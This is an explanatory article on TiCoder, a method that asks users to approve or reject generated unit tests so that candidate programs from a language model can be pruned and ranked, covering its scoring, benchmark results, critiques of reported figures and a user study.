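# TiCoder: clarifying what a user wants from AI-generated code by asking about tests

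## How TiCoder turns a vague request into questions about tests

TiCoder is both a method for getting a language model to write the program a person wants and the research software that implements it. A language model can turn an English sentence into working Python, but the sentence often doesn't specify which of several programs the person wants. Before the person sees any code, TiCoder shows them an input to the future program and a proposed output, and asks whether the pair matches what they meant. It then discards the generated programs that are inconsistent with the answer. After one or more such questions, the person receives the remaining programs and the tests they approved.

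Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft Research developed TiCoder with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, San Diego. They posted a first paper in August 2022 and revised it in October 2023. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, including Lahiri, described the procedure again in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), published in IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering, and added a study with programmers.

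### A request with more than one reading

The journal paper's running example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises for entry-level programmers. The exercise asks for a function that returns true if a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore" and false otherwise. Most readers would accept `"aa_bb"` and reject the empty string, but it is unclear whether the function should accept `"aa_bb_cc"`. "Sequences" could mean two or three, and "an underscore" could mean one in the whole string or one between each pair of neighbouring sequences. The word "contains" is also ambiguous, since a string with digits around `aa_bb` arguably contains what the exercise describes.

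Fakhoury and colleagues gave this request to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, and got several plausible programs that handled the easy strings correctly. Some programs the model may produce also accept `"aa_bb_cc"`. The benchmark's correct program, or reference solution, rejects it because the exercise requires exactly two sequences. A user who sees only a list of suggestions has to read the code to find that difference, and GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, could show up to ten suggestions at once.

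User intent is what the person requesting a program wants it to do, whether or not they state it in the request. A candidate is one of the programs that a language model generates for the same request. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a function on a chosen input and checks the result, for instance by asserting that the function returns `True` for `"aa_bb_cc"`. When TiCoder asks the user about such a test, it is called a clarifying test. Once the user approves it, the test serves as a partial specification, a statement that every acceptable program must satisfy but that many wrong programs may satisfy as well. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses that term for turning an informal request into statements that a machine can check a program against. These statements range from tests, at the less complete end, to statements complete enough to generate the program from.

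### Where the idea comes from

Using examples to resolve ambiguity predates language models. In programming by example, the user gives a few inputs and their outputs, and the software searches for a program that fits them. FlashFill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013, transforms columns of text this way. But a few examples always fit many programs, and the user may stop giving examples too soon. In *Interactive Program Synthesis*, Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) therefore had the software choose questions to ask the user. It gave each possible question a "disambiguation score" for how much ambiguity the answer would resolve, and asked a question only when its score passed a threshold.

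TiCoder's other precursor is oracle-guided synthesis. An oracle is anything that can answer questions about how the correct program behaves without providing the program itself. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) defines the general problem as finding a program that meets a specification the synthesizer can access only through the oracle. In the version described in *Sciduction* (2012), a constraint solver looks for two programs that fit all the answers so far and an input on which their outputs differ. The oracle supplies the correct output for that input, which rules out at least one of the two programs, and the search continues. The oracle may be a human user.

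TiCoder asks this kind of question too, but finds it with a language model instead of a solver. A solver can reason about programs built from a small library of components, but Fakhoury and colleagues regard that approach as inconceivable for a general-purpose language such as Python. So the model proposes inputs, and TiCoder runs the candidate programs to see which inputs give different outputs. This works for ordinary code, but it doesn't guarantee that TiCoder will find every difference. If two candidates differ only on inputs that none of the generated tests contain, TiCoder will treat them as the same.

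### Generating candidates and tests

The user provides a function header and an English description, and may include preceding code. TiCoder sends these to the language model and collects a set of candidate implementations. To get tests, it sends the same material again with `pass`, Python's do-nothing statement, as the function body, followed by the start of a test function that stops partway through an assertion. The model completes the assertion with an input and an expected output. Because the body is empty, the model bases its tests on the description rather than on any one candidate's code.

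The number of candidates and tests to request is configurable. Fakhoury and colleagues used 100 candidates and 50 tests per problem on the benchmarks, while Microsoft's released *TiCoder* repository requests ten candidates by default. Both use a sampling temperature of 0.8, which makes the model's outputs fairly varied. TiCoder needs this variety because it can only ask about differences among the candidates. If all of them share a misreading of the request, TiCoder won't ask about it.

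Tests generated by a language model need some repair. A test may contain several assertions, and a user's rejection doesn't show which one was wrong, so the software can split it into tests with one assertion each. The model may also generate a test with an input on which the candidate programs give different outputs, but an expected output that none of them produces. Every candidate then fails, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

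In the first TiCoder paper, rewriting tests is a separate component. TiCoder can run the candidates on a test's input and replace the model's guessed output with one that a candidate returns. If the candidates disagree on that input, at least one passes the rewritten test and at least one fails it. The user still decides whether the new output is right, so the rewriting does not assume that any candidate is correct. The journal paper's outline of the procedure has no rewriting step between generating tests and running them.

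### Choosing which test to ask about

TiCoder next runs every test on every candidate and records which pass. A test that all candidates pass, or that all of them fail, is useless for choosing between them. A test that splits them evenly removes about half whatever the user replies. The discrimination score measures how close a test comes to this. Let G⁺ be the set of remaining candidates that pass test t, and G⁻ the set that fail its assertion. Then

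score(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|),

or in words the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. The score is 0 if both groups are empty. Candidates that crash on the input belong to neither group, since Fakhoury and colleagues take a crash as a sign that the function is not meant to handle that input. TiCoder asks about the test with the highest score.

If a test has a score of s, a plain "yes" or "no" will remove at least s/(1 + s) of the candidates that did not crash, which is half for a score of 1 and a third for a score of 1/2. Five questions that each split the candidates evenly would reduce 100 candidates to about three.

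Information theory also justifies TiCoder's way of ranking tests. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) showed that the most informative question is, informally, the one whose answer we know least about. If a share p of the candidates pass a test and all candidates are equally likely to be right, a yes-or-no answer carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is highest, at one bit, when the split is even and falls as the split becomes more lopsided, so it ranks the tests in the same order as TiCoder's simpler ratio.

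TiCoder makes the simplifying assumption that all candidates are equally likely, so twenty candidates that share one mistake count as twenty votes in the split. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) instead weights the sampled programs by their probability under an explicit prior. TiCoder's released code can also choose tests at random or take the model's first test unfiltered, which gives a baseline to compare the score with.

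### What each answer removes

The user can answer "yes" (the test matches their intent), "no" (it does not), or "undefined" (the function is not meant to handle this input). For example, a square-root function for real numbers is undefined on −4. Suppose the test pairs input i with output o. If the user says "yes", TiCoder removes every candidate program that does not return o on i. If the user says "no", it removes every candidate that does. If the user says "undefined", it removes nothing, because a correct program may do anything on an input it is not meant to handle.

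These replies make up the pass/fail mode, which the papers call TiCoder-PassFail. In the output mode, TiCoder-Output, a user who says "no" can also supply the correct output o′, and TiCoder then removes every candidate that returns something else. An earlier paper, *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021), makes the same distinction between a membership query, which asks whether a given input-output pair is permitted, and an input-output query, which asks for the output.

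In an example of Lahiri's, the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, and one clarifying test proposes that `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` should give `[2,2]`. The user says "no", which Lahiri takes to mean that the user wants a set, with each shared element listed once. Strictly, the "no" rules out only the output `[2,2]`. A faulty program that compares every element of one list with every element of the other would return `[2,2,2,2]`, so the "no" would not rule it out. If the user supplies the output `[2]`, that program is ruled out too. The output mode adds almost nothing for the lowercase-letters function, because it can only return true or false, and rejecting one already gives the other.

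So the output mode gets more information from a rejected test and relies less on the language model to guess the right output, but it takes more work for the user. The pass/fail mode is easier to answer, and it extends more easily to tests that are not simple pairs of input and output. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. A test for it may add and remove several items and then check that the next removal yields a particular element. A user can judge a finished check like this with a yes or no, but writing the right one from scratch is a small programming task. Socrates, the system in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), makes answering easier in a different way, by looking for a readable condition under which candidate programs behave differently and building a multiple-choice question around it.

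TiCoder ranks tests the same way in both modes, although ranking them by the variety of outputs would suit the output mode better. Imagine ten candidates and two inputs. On the first input, five candidates return one value and five return another, so a test that proposes either value scores 1. On the second input, all ten return different values, so any test scores at most 1/9. The first input therefore ranks higher, which is sensible in the pass/fail mode. In the output mode, however, a user who supplies the correct value for the second input would cut the ten candidates to one, while the first input would leave five. The difference may matter little in practice, because the released code supports corrected outputs only when the reference solution supplies them in place of a user.

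### Re-ranking and stopping

Several candidate programs usually remain after the user answers a question. TiCoder ranks them by how many of the generated tests each one passes, because a correct program should pass more of the tests than a wrong one. This holds only if enough of the tests are right. TiCoder can then recompute the discrimination scores on the remaining candidates and ask about another test. An option in Microsoft's release also sends the approved tests back to the model, which uses them to generate new candidates.

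The questions end after a fixed number or when no tests remain. The default in the released code is one question, and the benchmark runs used up to five. Le and colleagues' threshold would be a natural addition because it would spare the user questions that barely divide the candidates. The user then receives the ranked candidates and the approved tests, and can rerun the tests whenever the code changes.

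### Three candidates and three tests

Fakhoury and colleagues work through the lowercase-letters request with three candidates. Candidate c1 is wrong because it lets the first sequence begin with a capital letter. Candidate c2 is wrong because it allows further sequences after the second. Candidate c3 is correct, and its core is the pattern `^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$`, which matches one or more lowercase letters, an underscore, one or more lowercase letters, and nothing else. (The program printed in the paper's introduction appears to lack the first plus sign. As printed, it would reject `"aa_bb"`, the very string in the test below it. w3resource's *Python* exercise on the same task has both plus signs.)

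The model has also written three tests, and only t3 matches the user's intent. The strings in the table are illustrations that reproduce the paper's pattern of passes and failures. The proposed output is `True` in every test.

| | t1: `"Aa_bb"` | t2: `"aa_bb_cc"` | t3: `"aa_bb"` | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| c2 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| c3 (correct) | fail | fail | pass | 1 |
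| Discrimination score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | |

Before the user answers any questions, c1 ranks first and the correct program ranks last, because two of the three tests are wrong and c1 happens to agree with both. Nobody has checked the tests yet. CodeT, an earlier system, also ranks candidates by generated tests that no user has confirmed.

Asking about t3 wouldn't help TiCoder choose between the three candidates, since they all pass it. The other two tests tie at 1/2. If the question is about t2 and the user says "no", TiCoder discards c1 and c2, which both returned the rejected output. That leaves c3, the correct program, which had been ranked last.

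If TiCoder asks about t1 instead, the "no" removes only c1. t2 now splits the two remaining candidates evenly, so its score rises to 1 and TiCoder asks about it next. A second "no" removes c2, leaving the same program after two questions instead of one. The two tests start with equal scores because the score depends on the sizes of the groups, not on which answer is likelier. If the user had meant to accept capitals at the start, t1 would have been the quicker question. The procedure also assumes every answer is correct, so a mistaken "yes" to t2 would have removed the correct program and kept the two wrong ones.

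### A question that teaches nothing

An even split does not guarantee a useful answer. In another MBPP exercise, the task is to write a function named `zero_count` that takes a list of numbers. One of the generated tests checks whether it returns 0 for an empty list. Fakhoury and colleagues ran this test on all 80 distinct candidates from code-davinci-002, another OpenAI model. Eight passed, 11 failed, and 61 crashed. The score ignores the crashes, so it is 8/11, or about 0.73. That is the highest of any test for this problem, so TiCoder asks about this test first.

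The reference solution, which answered in the user's place, also crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. So the answer is "undefined", and the pruning rule keeps all 80 candidates. The output mode doesn't eliminate any either, since there is no correct output to supply.

The score ignored the 61 of 80 programs that crashed, though so many crashes suggested that the exercise wasn't meant to cover the empty list. If crashes counted as failures, the score would drop to 8/72, about 0.11, and an evenly split test on an ordinary list would rank above it. But the altered score would also push the question down when the empty list is a case that the user cares about and most candidates get wrong. Microsoft's release offers a partial remedy, an option that counts only accepted tests towards the limit on questions, so an "undefined" answer still takes the user's time but doesn't count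 towards the limit.

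## Measuring the accuracy gain with simulated answers

In the example with three candidates, one or two answers were enough to find the correct program. Testing whether this works in general takes hundreds of problems, and someone or something has to answer the questions for each one. Di and Zhang (2025) had the same difficulty with a different interactive tool in *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding*. Recruiting enough developers would have cost too much, so Di played the user for 306 problems. TiCoder's developers automated the user's answers instead.

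### The benchmarks and the simulated user

Lahiri, Naik and colleagues (2022) ran TiCoder on MBPP in the first paper on the method, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. Their 2023 revision added HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem in the two benchmarks has an English description, a reference solution and a few tests that are hidden from TiCoder and used only to score the final code.

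The TiCoder experiments use a cleaned-up set of 427 problems from MBPP, which originally had 974. MBPP's creators made the smaller set because some of the descriptions were ambiguous, as Di and Zhang note. Using it makes the scoring more reliable but removes some of the unclear requests that TiCoder is meant for. Many HumanEval descriptions contain sample inputs and outputs, which Fakhoury and colleagues deleted because a model could copy them when asked to write a test.

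The researchers stored each model's 100 candidate programs and 50 tests per problem and reused them in every run with that model. Differences between runs therefore come from the choice of questions and the ranking, not from chance variation in the generated programs.

The reference solution stands in for the user. The software runs this solution on the test's input and answers "yes" if the solution returns the proposed output, "no" if it returns something else and "undefined" if it crashes. In the output mode, the returned value serves as the correction.

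### How the scores work

The usual measure of code generation is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs drawn at random from a model's output passes all the hidden tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard formula. If the model generates n programs for a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k programs are wrong.

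With one draw, the formula reduces to c/n. A problem with 30 correct candidates out of 100 therefore scores 0.3 on pass@1. It scores 1 on pass@100, because a draw of all 100 candidates must include a correct one. Pass@100 is thus the share of problems for which the model wrote at least one correct program. It is also the highest accuracy TiCoder could reach in these experiments, since discarding and re-ranking candidates can't produce a new correct program. For OpenAI's code-davinci-002, usually called Codex, pass@100 was 89.75% on MBPP and 91.49% on HumanEval. TiCoder could not have solved the remaining 44 MBPP problems or 14 HumanEval problems, however many questions it asked.

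TiCoder returns a ranked list, so its measure, pass@1@m, is simpler. It is the share of problems whose top-ranked candidate passes the hidden tests after m questions.

Pass@1 measures the accuracy of a program drawn at random from a deliberately varied set, while pass@1@1 measures the accuracy of the top-ranked program in that set after one question. Part of any difference between them comes from the ranking, which doesn't require a user. A fair estimate of what the question adds therefore needs a baseline that also chooses a program well.

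### Codex after one question and after five

Lahiri and colleagues included two such baselines in the 2023 revision. In the first, Codex wrote a single program at temperature 0, where a model gives roughly its most likely answer. The second was CodeT, which relies on unconfirmed tests. It groups the candidate programs by which tests they pass, and favours both programs that pass many tests and tests that many programs pass.

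| Codex (share of problems solved) | Questions | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate (pass@1) | 0 | 48.24% | 30.49% |
| One sample at temperature 0 | 0 | 61.59% | 44.02% |
| CodeT | 0 | 63.70% | 58.54% |
| TiCoder, pass/fail mode | 1 | 70.73% | 55.28% |
| TiCoder, pass/fail mode | 5 | 85.94% | 84.47% |

One question raises accuracy by 22 points on MBPP and 25 on HumanEval over a random candidate, and by 9 and 11 points over the temperature-0 sample. Compared with CodeT, it adds 7 points on MBPP but loses 3 on HumanEval, where a better way of ranking unconfirmed tests helped more than one answer from a user who is always right. The two methods could be combined, which the developers left for future work.

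The five-question results are much harder to explain by ranking alone. They exceed CodeT by 22 points on MBPP and 26 on HumanEval, and fall short of the ceiling by about 4 and 7 points. In the 2022 version, questions after the fifth added little.

The user also gets approved tests. In the 2023 runs, the first question produced a test that the simulated user accepted for 61.12% of MBPP problems and 73.17% of HumanEval problems. Within ten questions, the shares rose to 87.12% and 95.73%. These rates are a weak measure of quality on their own because, as Lahiri and colleagues point out, a tool that always proposed `assert True` would have every test accepted. Rejected tests are useful too, since they can remove just as many wrong programs.

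### Which parts of TiCoder matter

An ablation removes one component of a system at a time and measures how much performance drops. The results below, for Codex on MBPP, come from the 2022 version of the paper, whose default scores differ slightly from those in the revision.

| Configuration | After 1 question | After 5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 70.49% | 85.48% |
| Tests chosen at random | 62.06% | 71.89% |
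| Candidates not ranked by tests passed | 67.52% | 82.88% |
| Expected outputs not rewritten | 68.85% | 81.84% |
| Tests not cut to one assertion | 70.27% | 80.85% |
| A candidate's code in the test prompt, instead of `pass` | 69.09% | 83.61% |

The choice of test matters most. In the 2023 revision, choosing tests at random instead of by the discrimination score lowered accuracy after five questions from 85.94% to 71.89% on MBPP and from 84.47% to 57.76% on HumanEval. Five random questions did only slightly better than one question chosen by the score, which reached 70.73% and 55.28%. This is the best evidence that the score is worth using, despite its trouble with cases like the empty list.

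A still simpler setup did worse and barely improved accuracy on this benchmark. When TiCoder asked about Codex's tests as they came, with no repair, selection or ranking of the candidates, one question raised accuracy from 48.39% to only 48.61%.

Lahiri and colleagues also tried using the benchmark's own hidden tests as the questions, which no real tool could do. Accuracy on MBPP after one question was then about 82%, 11 or 12 points above the default, so better questions would have increased the gain from a single answer.

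Ranking the candidates helps when the user looks only at the first program, but it lowers accuracy when the user looks at five, which the table doesn't show. In that case, accuracy after one question was 79.39% with the ranking and 81.39% without. This is probably because similar programs pass similar numbers of tests, so variants of one mistake fill the top five places.

### Seven models in the journal paper

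Fakhoury and colleagues extended the benchmark runs to seven models. Four are older completion models, which continue a given text: Codex, text-davinci-003, and two small open models from Salesforce, CodeGen-6B and CodeGen2.5-7B. The other three are chat models, including GPT-4-turbo. Accuracy rose for every model, enough for weak models to catch up with strong ones. On MBPP, CodeGen-6B solved 14.85% of problems without questions and 49.97% after four questions. Text-davinci-003, which is about thirty times as large, solved slightly fewer without questions.

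A question helps less when the model rarely writes a correct program. On HumanEval, CodeGen-6B's accuracy rose from 11.41% to only 15.32% after one question in pass/fail mode. For more than half of the problems, none of its 100 candidates was correct.

The journal paper's Codex scores in pass/fail mode are lower than those in the 2023 revision, though the starting points are nearly the same. After five questions, they are 81.97% on MBPP and 74.37% on HumanEval, 4 and 10 points lower. The missing rewriting step probably explains much of the drop. On MBPP, the 2022 ablation without rewriting gave 68.85% after one question and 81.84% after five, close to the journal paper's 68.42% and 81.97%.

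The paper's results table doesn't support its reported average accuracy gain for TiCoder. The abstract gives the gain as 45.97 percentage points within five questions, across all models and both benchmarks, while the body gives 45.73. Averaging the table's output-mode gains after five questions over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark gives about 33.5 points. The average gain is 43.9 points for the four older models and 19.6 for the three chat models. These averages are this reference's own calculations, not the paper's.

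The average gain of 33.5 points is still large, but the difference between older and newer models matters more. Chat models started from higher scores, so they had less room to improve. The abstract's figure is above the average even for the older models, so it is a poor guide to how much a better model would gain.

Two further claims are inconsistent with the same table. The first is that accuracy in pass/fail mode always stays within 9% of accuracy in output mode. After five questions, CodeGen-6B on HumanEval reached 29.56% in pass/fail mode and 48.12% in output mode, and the gap exceeds 9 points in five of the 14 pairs. The second is that Codex with one question beats all three chat models without questions on MBPP. Codex reached 68.42% in pass/fail mode, while GPT-4-turbo reached 69.80%.

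The 48.12% is doubtful. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the four older models, gave 33.14% instead, with the same pass/fail score of 29.56%. It also put CodeGen-6B's pass@100 on HumanEval at 43.55%. If both versions used the same candidates, as the unchanged pass/fail score suggests, then 43.55% is the ceiling and 48.12% can't be right. Restoring the old value would lower the average over all 14 pairs by about one point. The earlier version's claims match its table more closely. It reported an average gain of 38.43 points, and the table gives 38.2.

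### Giving the tests to the model instead

A user who already has tests in mind could add them to the request. Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepts long inputs, by putting the benchmark's hidden tests into the prompt. On MBPP, the model solved 67.13% of problems with no tests in the prompt, 78.26% with one test and 80.88% with all of them. TiCoder reached 81.56% with one question in pass/fail mode. On HumanEval, the model solved 65.25% with one test in the prompt and 70.39% with all of them, while TiCoder reached 76.10%.

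A model given the exact tests its program must pass can still fail them on roughly a fifth of MBPP problems. TiCoder runs the programs and discards any that contradict an approved test.

But only TiCoder benefits from running code in this comparison. A user with a full set of tests could ask for five programs, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. The paper's pass@5 scores show how well that would work, because the tests in the prompt are the ones used for scoring: 91.58% on MBPP and 86.99% on HumanEval, both well above TiCoder's scores after one question. The experiment is therefore good evidence for running tests on the candidates, but weaker evidence for asking questions, which is useful mainly to people who don't have the tests yet.

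### Why the scores flatter the method

The simulated user answers every question without error. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound, and the programmers in their own study did answer some questions wrongly. The simulated user can also give a definite answer where a person would not. Lahiri and colleagues give the example of testing a Fibonacci function with the input −3. A person might well say that the question makes no sense. But if the reference solution returns some number instead of crashing, the simulated user will answer "no", and TiCoder will remove candidates because of how the reference solution happens to handle an invalid input.

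Other researchers have tried less perfect simulated users. In *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025), the user is a language model that can see the reference solution and comments on the code in its own words. In *ConAIR* (2024), Dong, Sun and colleagues ran their own test-based method with two simulated users, the reference solution and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which could not see that solution. o1 supplied wrong outputs in 8.6% of cases on HumanEval and 48.3% on MBPP. The researchers attribute the difference to MBPP's vaguer descriptions, which often leave out the types of the inputs and outputs.

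That error rate supports TiCoder's premise that somebody has to be asked, because a capable model often could not work out from the description alone what the function should return. It also suggests that on MBPP the reference solution reveals details that nobody could know from reading the request. A real user knows some of these, but others are probably quirks of the benchmark's code. Compared with answers from the reference solution, o1's frequent wrong answers reduced TiCoder's lead over the best competing technique on MBPP but did not eliminate it.

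A second advantage comes from a rule in the scoring. Suppose the request is to double an integer, and the only hidden test checks that 2 gives 4. If the model's program returns 4 for every input, it passes and counts as correct. TiCoder then asks whether 1 should give 2, the user says "yes", and TiCoder discards the program. The user is better off without it, but the measured accuracy for this problem drops from 1 to 0.

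Lahiri and colleagues, who give this example, never remove a candidate that passes all the hidden tests, whatever the simulated user answers, so the score doesn't fall as the number of questions rises. But the tests used for scoring then help decide which candidates are kept, which can't happen in real use. This rule matters most when there are few hidden tests, and MBPP has only about three per problem by Dong and colleagues' count.

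On HumanEval, deleting the sample inputs and outputs probably also made TiCoder's gains larger. GPT-4-turbo solved 62.62% of the altered problems without questions. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports 87.8% for GPT-4-1106, a GPT-4-turbo release, on the standard benchmark, using sampling with as little randomness as possible. Some of that difference comes from the sampling, but the deleted examples also contain the kind of information that a clarifying test recovers. The researchers had a good reason to delete them, but a user who includes examples in the request has less to gain from being asked.

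### What has changed since

These results come from models that are now several generations old. OpenAI withdrew Codex from public use in March 2023, and the benchmarks have become too easy to be very informative about leading models. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* reported a score of 91.0% for GPT-4o on HumanEval in 2024. A survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), lists a method with which GPT-4o scores 98.7% on MBPP. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes both benchmarks as "relatively easy by 2025 standards".

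Researchers have responded with stricter versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more hidden tests. HumanEval+ has about 765 tests per problem, compared with about eight in the original. The method that reached 98.7% on MBPP scored 80.7% on MBPP+, so a good part of its apparent success on MBPP may come from having too few tests. GPT-4.1 solved 89.6% of HumanEval+ in the baseline condition of *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. Small open models have improved too. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the best of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 78.0% on HumanEval+. The similarly sized CodeGen2.5-7B solved 21.39% of HumanEval in the TiCoder runs, with the weaker tests and without the examples.

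Nobody seems to have published a rerun of TiCoder on models from 2025 or 2026. (*TICoder* (2026), a framework for generating code inside large repositories, is unrelated despite the similar name.) The nearest substitute is work by Dong and colleagues, published in its final form as *ConTested* (2025). Their tool shows the user the test that the fewest candidates pass, since that test is most likely to be wrong, and the user corrects its output if necessary. The model then repairs the programs that fail the corrected test. Because the tool can write new code after each answer, the ceiling that limits TiCoder doesn't apply to it.

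When the reference solution or o1 answered about four questions per problem, this approach produced relative improvements of 33% on average in GPT-3.5's scores, 17% in GPT-4o's and 9% in o1's. The o1 figure comes from only 25 HumanEval problems. The gains shrank as the models improved, much as they did between the older models and the chat models in TiCoder's results. Feedback on tests still helped the stronger models of 2024, but they made fewer errors to correct on short exercises like these.

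## What happened when programmers answered the questions

Using the reference solution to answer TiCoder's questions gives instant answers and rules out misreadings. To see how people would do, Fakhoury and colleagues ran a controlled study in which 15 programmers checked AI-generated code with and without clarifying tests. The researchers measured whether the questions helped programmers find the correct program, and whether answering them took more time and effort than it saved.

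### Three tasks and three assistants

The researchers recruited 18 people through distribution lists and personal contacts, and used three of them to pilot the study. Eleven of the other 15 had more than five years' experience with Python. Five used an AI programming assistant daily, and five rarely or never used one. Each session was a video call of about 45 minutes, for which participants received $15.

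All three tasks came from MBPP. LowerUnderscore, the lowercase-letters exercise, involves matching a text pattern. FirstMissing involves finding the smallest number, counting up from 0, that is missing from a sorted list of integers. MaxProduct involves finding the largest product of the numbers in an increasing, unbroken stretch of a list. Participants had up to 15 minutes for each task.

Everyone who worked on a task started from the same five candidate programs. Four were faulty programs generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers used these rather than planting bugs themselves because users would meet such errors in practice. The fifth was MBPP's reference solution, adjusted where necessary to handle invalid inputs. Participants could copy the programs into their own editor and run them, but could not change the request or the suggested code. They had to decide which candidate, if any,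 was correct.

According to the paper, each person used a different assistant for each task. The first assistant asked no questions and listed all five candidates in random order, much as Copilot's suggestion panel does. The second worked in pass/fail mode and asked whether each of two tests should pass. The third worked in a stricter version of output mode that showed the same two inputs without any proposed output, so participants always had to work out the answer themselves. The second and third assistants then discarded the candidates that contradicted the answers and listed the rest in random order. Participants who answered correctly had three or four candidates left.

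### Accuracy and time

| Average per task | No questions | Pass/fail mode | Output mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (share) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Cognitive load (out of 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Fakhoury and colleagues analysed each measure with a mixed-effects regression, which gives each participant and task a separate baseline so that a quick programmer or a hard task doesn't skew the comparison between assistants. The gain in correct judgements is statistically significant only in pass/fail mode (p = 0.001). The smaller gain in output mode could be due to chance. The paper's abstract attributes significantly better judgements to the workflow as a whole, but the improvement is significant in only one of its two modes.

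Output mode always scored higher than pass/fail mode with the simulated user, but pass/fail mode scored higher with people. The researchers report no significant difference between the two modes, so the study doesn't establish that pass/fail mode is better, but it does remove the reason for assuming that output mode is better.

People who had no questions to answer often failed to find an input that exposed the bug. Three of them chose wrong programs on LowerUnderscore, each a different one. One ran none of the code, and the other two wrote their own tests, which didn't reveal the error. On MaxProduct, two more participants guessed which program looked right and tested only some of the candidates. A clarifying test would have given these people an input on which the candidates differ.

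The times include answering the questions, and both groups that answered them were still faster on average. Neither difference is significant, so answering two questions probably did not noticeably slow people down. How participants worked affected their times more. Those who ran every candidate took much longer than those who skimmed the list and ran only the promising ones. One participant traced every program by hand, worked out its bug and then ran it to check, and got all three tasks right. Overall, though, time and correctness were almost uncorrelated (0.016).

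### How the study measured cognitive load

The researchers measured cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands, with questions from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX). Sandra Hart and a colleague developed the index at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

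In the full procedure, which Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) describe in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, each rating runs from 0 to 100. The person also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight w, which can be anything from 0 to 5. If r is the rating on that scale, the overall score is

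TLX = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), researchers commonly add or average the ratings without weighting them. This can change the score considerably. When seven people in Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's small survey rated a task involving a chart, the average score was 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without.

The TiCoder study left out physical demand and asked participants to rate mental demand, effort, pace, stress and their own success, each on a 20-point scale. The researchers added the five ratings without weighting them to get a total out of 100. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo accept that dropping a scale may be sensible when a study only compares one condition with another, as this one does. But the total can't be compared with scores from other studies, so a score of 45.5 is little help in judging whether checking code without questions is hard in absolute terms.

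Both modes reduced the load significantly, by 17.5 points in pass/fail mode and 16 in output mode. Mental demand and effort fell in both. Stress also fell significantly in pass/fail mode, and participants rated the pace better in output mode. These findings partly overlap because ratings on the TLX scales tend to rise and fall together.

Neither mode significantly changed how well participants thought they had done, although those in pass/fail mode were correct about twice as often. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real change in confidence. Still, their own impressions were apparently a poor guide to whether they had found the right program.

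Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that cognitive load was lower because people had fewer programs to read and the tests gave them concrete examples to reason about. One participant, using the assistant without questions, was confused by the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" in MaxProduct and asked whether it meant multiplying just two neighbouring numbers. This participant made up an example to check the point only after the interviewer had explained it. People who had the same difficulty but could see tests were able to point to one and ask about it.

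Expectations may also have influenced the ratings, since the participants knew which assistant they were using and the researchers had recruited some of them through personal contacts. The accuracy result is stronger evidence than the ratings because neither fact could easily have affected whether someone chose the right program.

### When people answered wrongly

The most revealing mistakes were on the FirstMissing task. One of its tests was `find_First_Missing([1,2,4,6]) == 0`, which is correct because the task says to start from 0 and the list doesn't contain 0. Everyone who saw this test in pass/fail mode accepted it. In output mode, participants saw only the list and had to supply the number. Half of them wrote 3, the first gap inside the list.

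Seeing the 0 may have reminded people of the starting point. They may also have been inclined to agree with whatever the assistant proposed. Fakhoury and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people might not have caught the error if the assistant had proposed 3.

The LowerUnderscore tests provide some evidence that participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever output was proposed. Both tests proposed a wrong output, such as `True` for `"Hello_world"`, and everyone in pass/fail mode rejected them. But the capital H is easy to spot, whereas 3 is a tempting answer to FirstMissing. The study never showed people a wrong output that tempting, so it did not test how well they would do on the questions where pass/fail mode is most likely to mislead them.

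Asking for the output didn't prevent mistakes on LowerUnderscore either. One of the five people in output mode wrote `True` for a string that the function should reject. (The paper's text assigns this result to the pass/fail assistant, evidently by mistake, since it has just reported that everyone using that assistant was right.)

A wrong answer does more damage than a wasted question. If the request allows only one output for an input, every correct program returns that output. Someone who wrongly writes 3 for `[1,2,4,6]` makes TiCoder keep only the programs that return 3, which removes every correct one. In pass/fail mode, accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one has the same effect. Later answers can't bring the correct programs back, because TiCoder only removes candidates.

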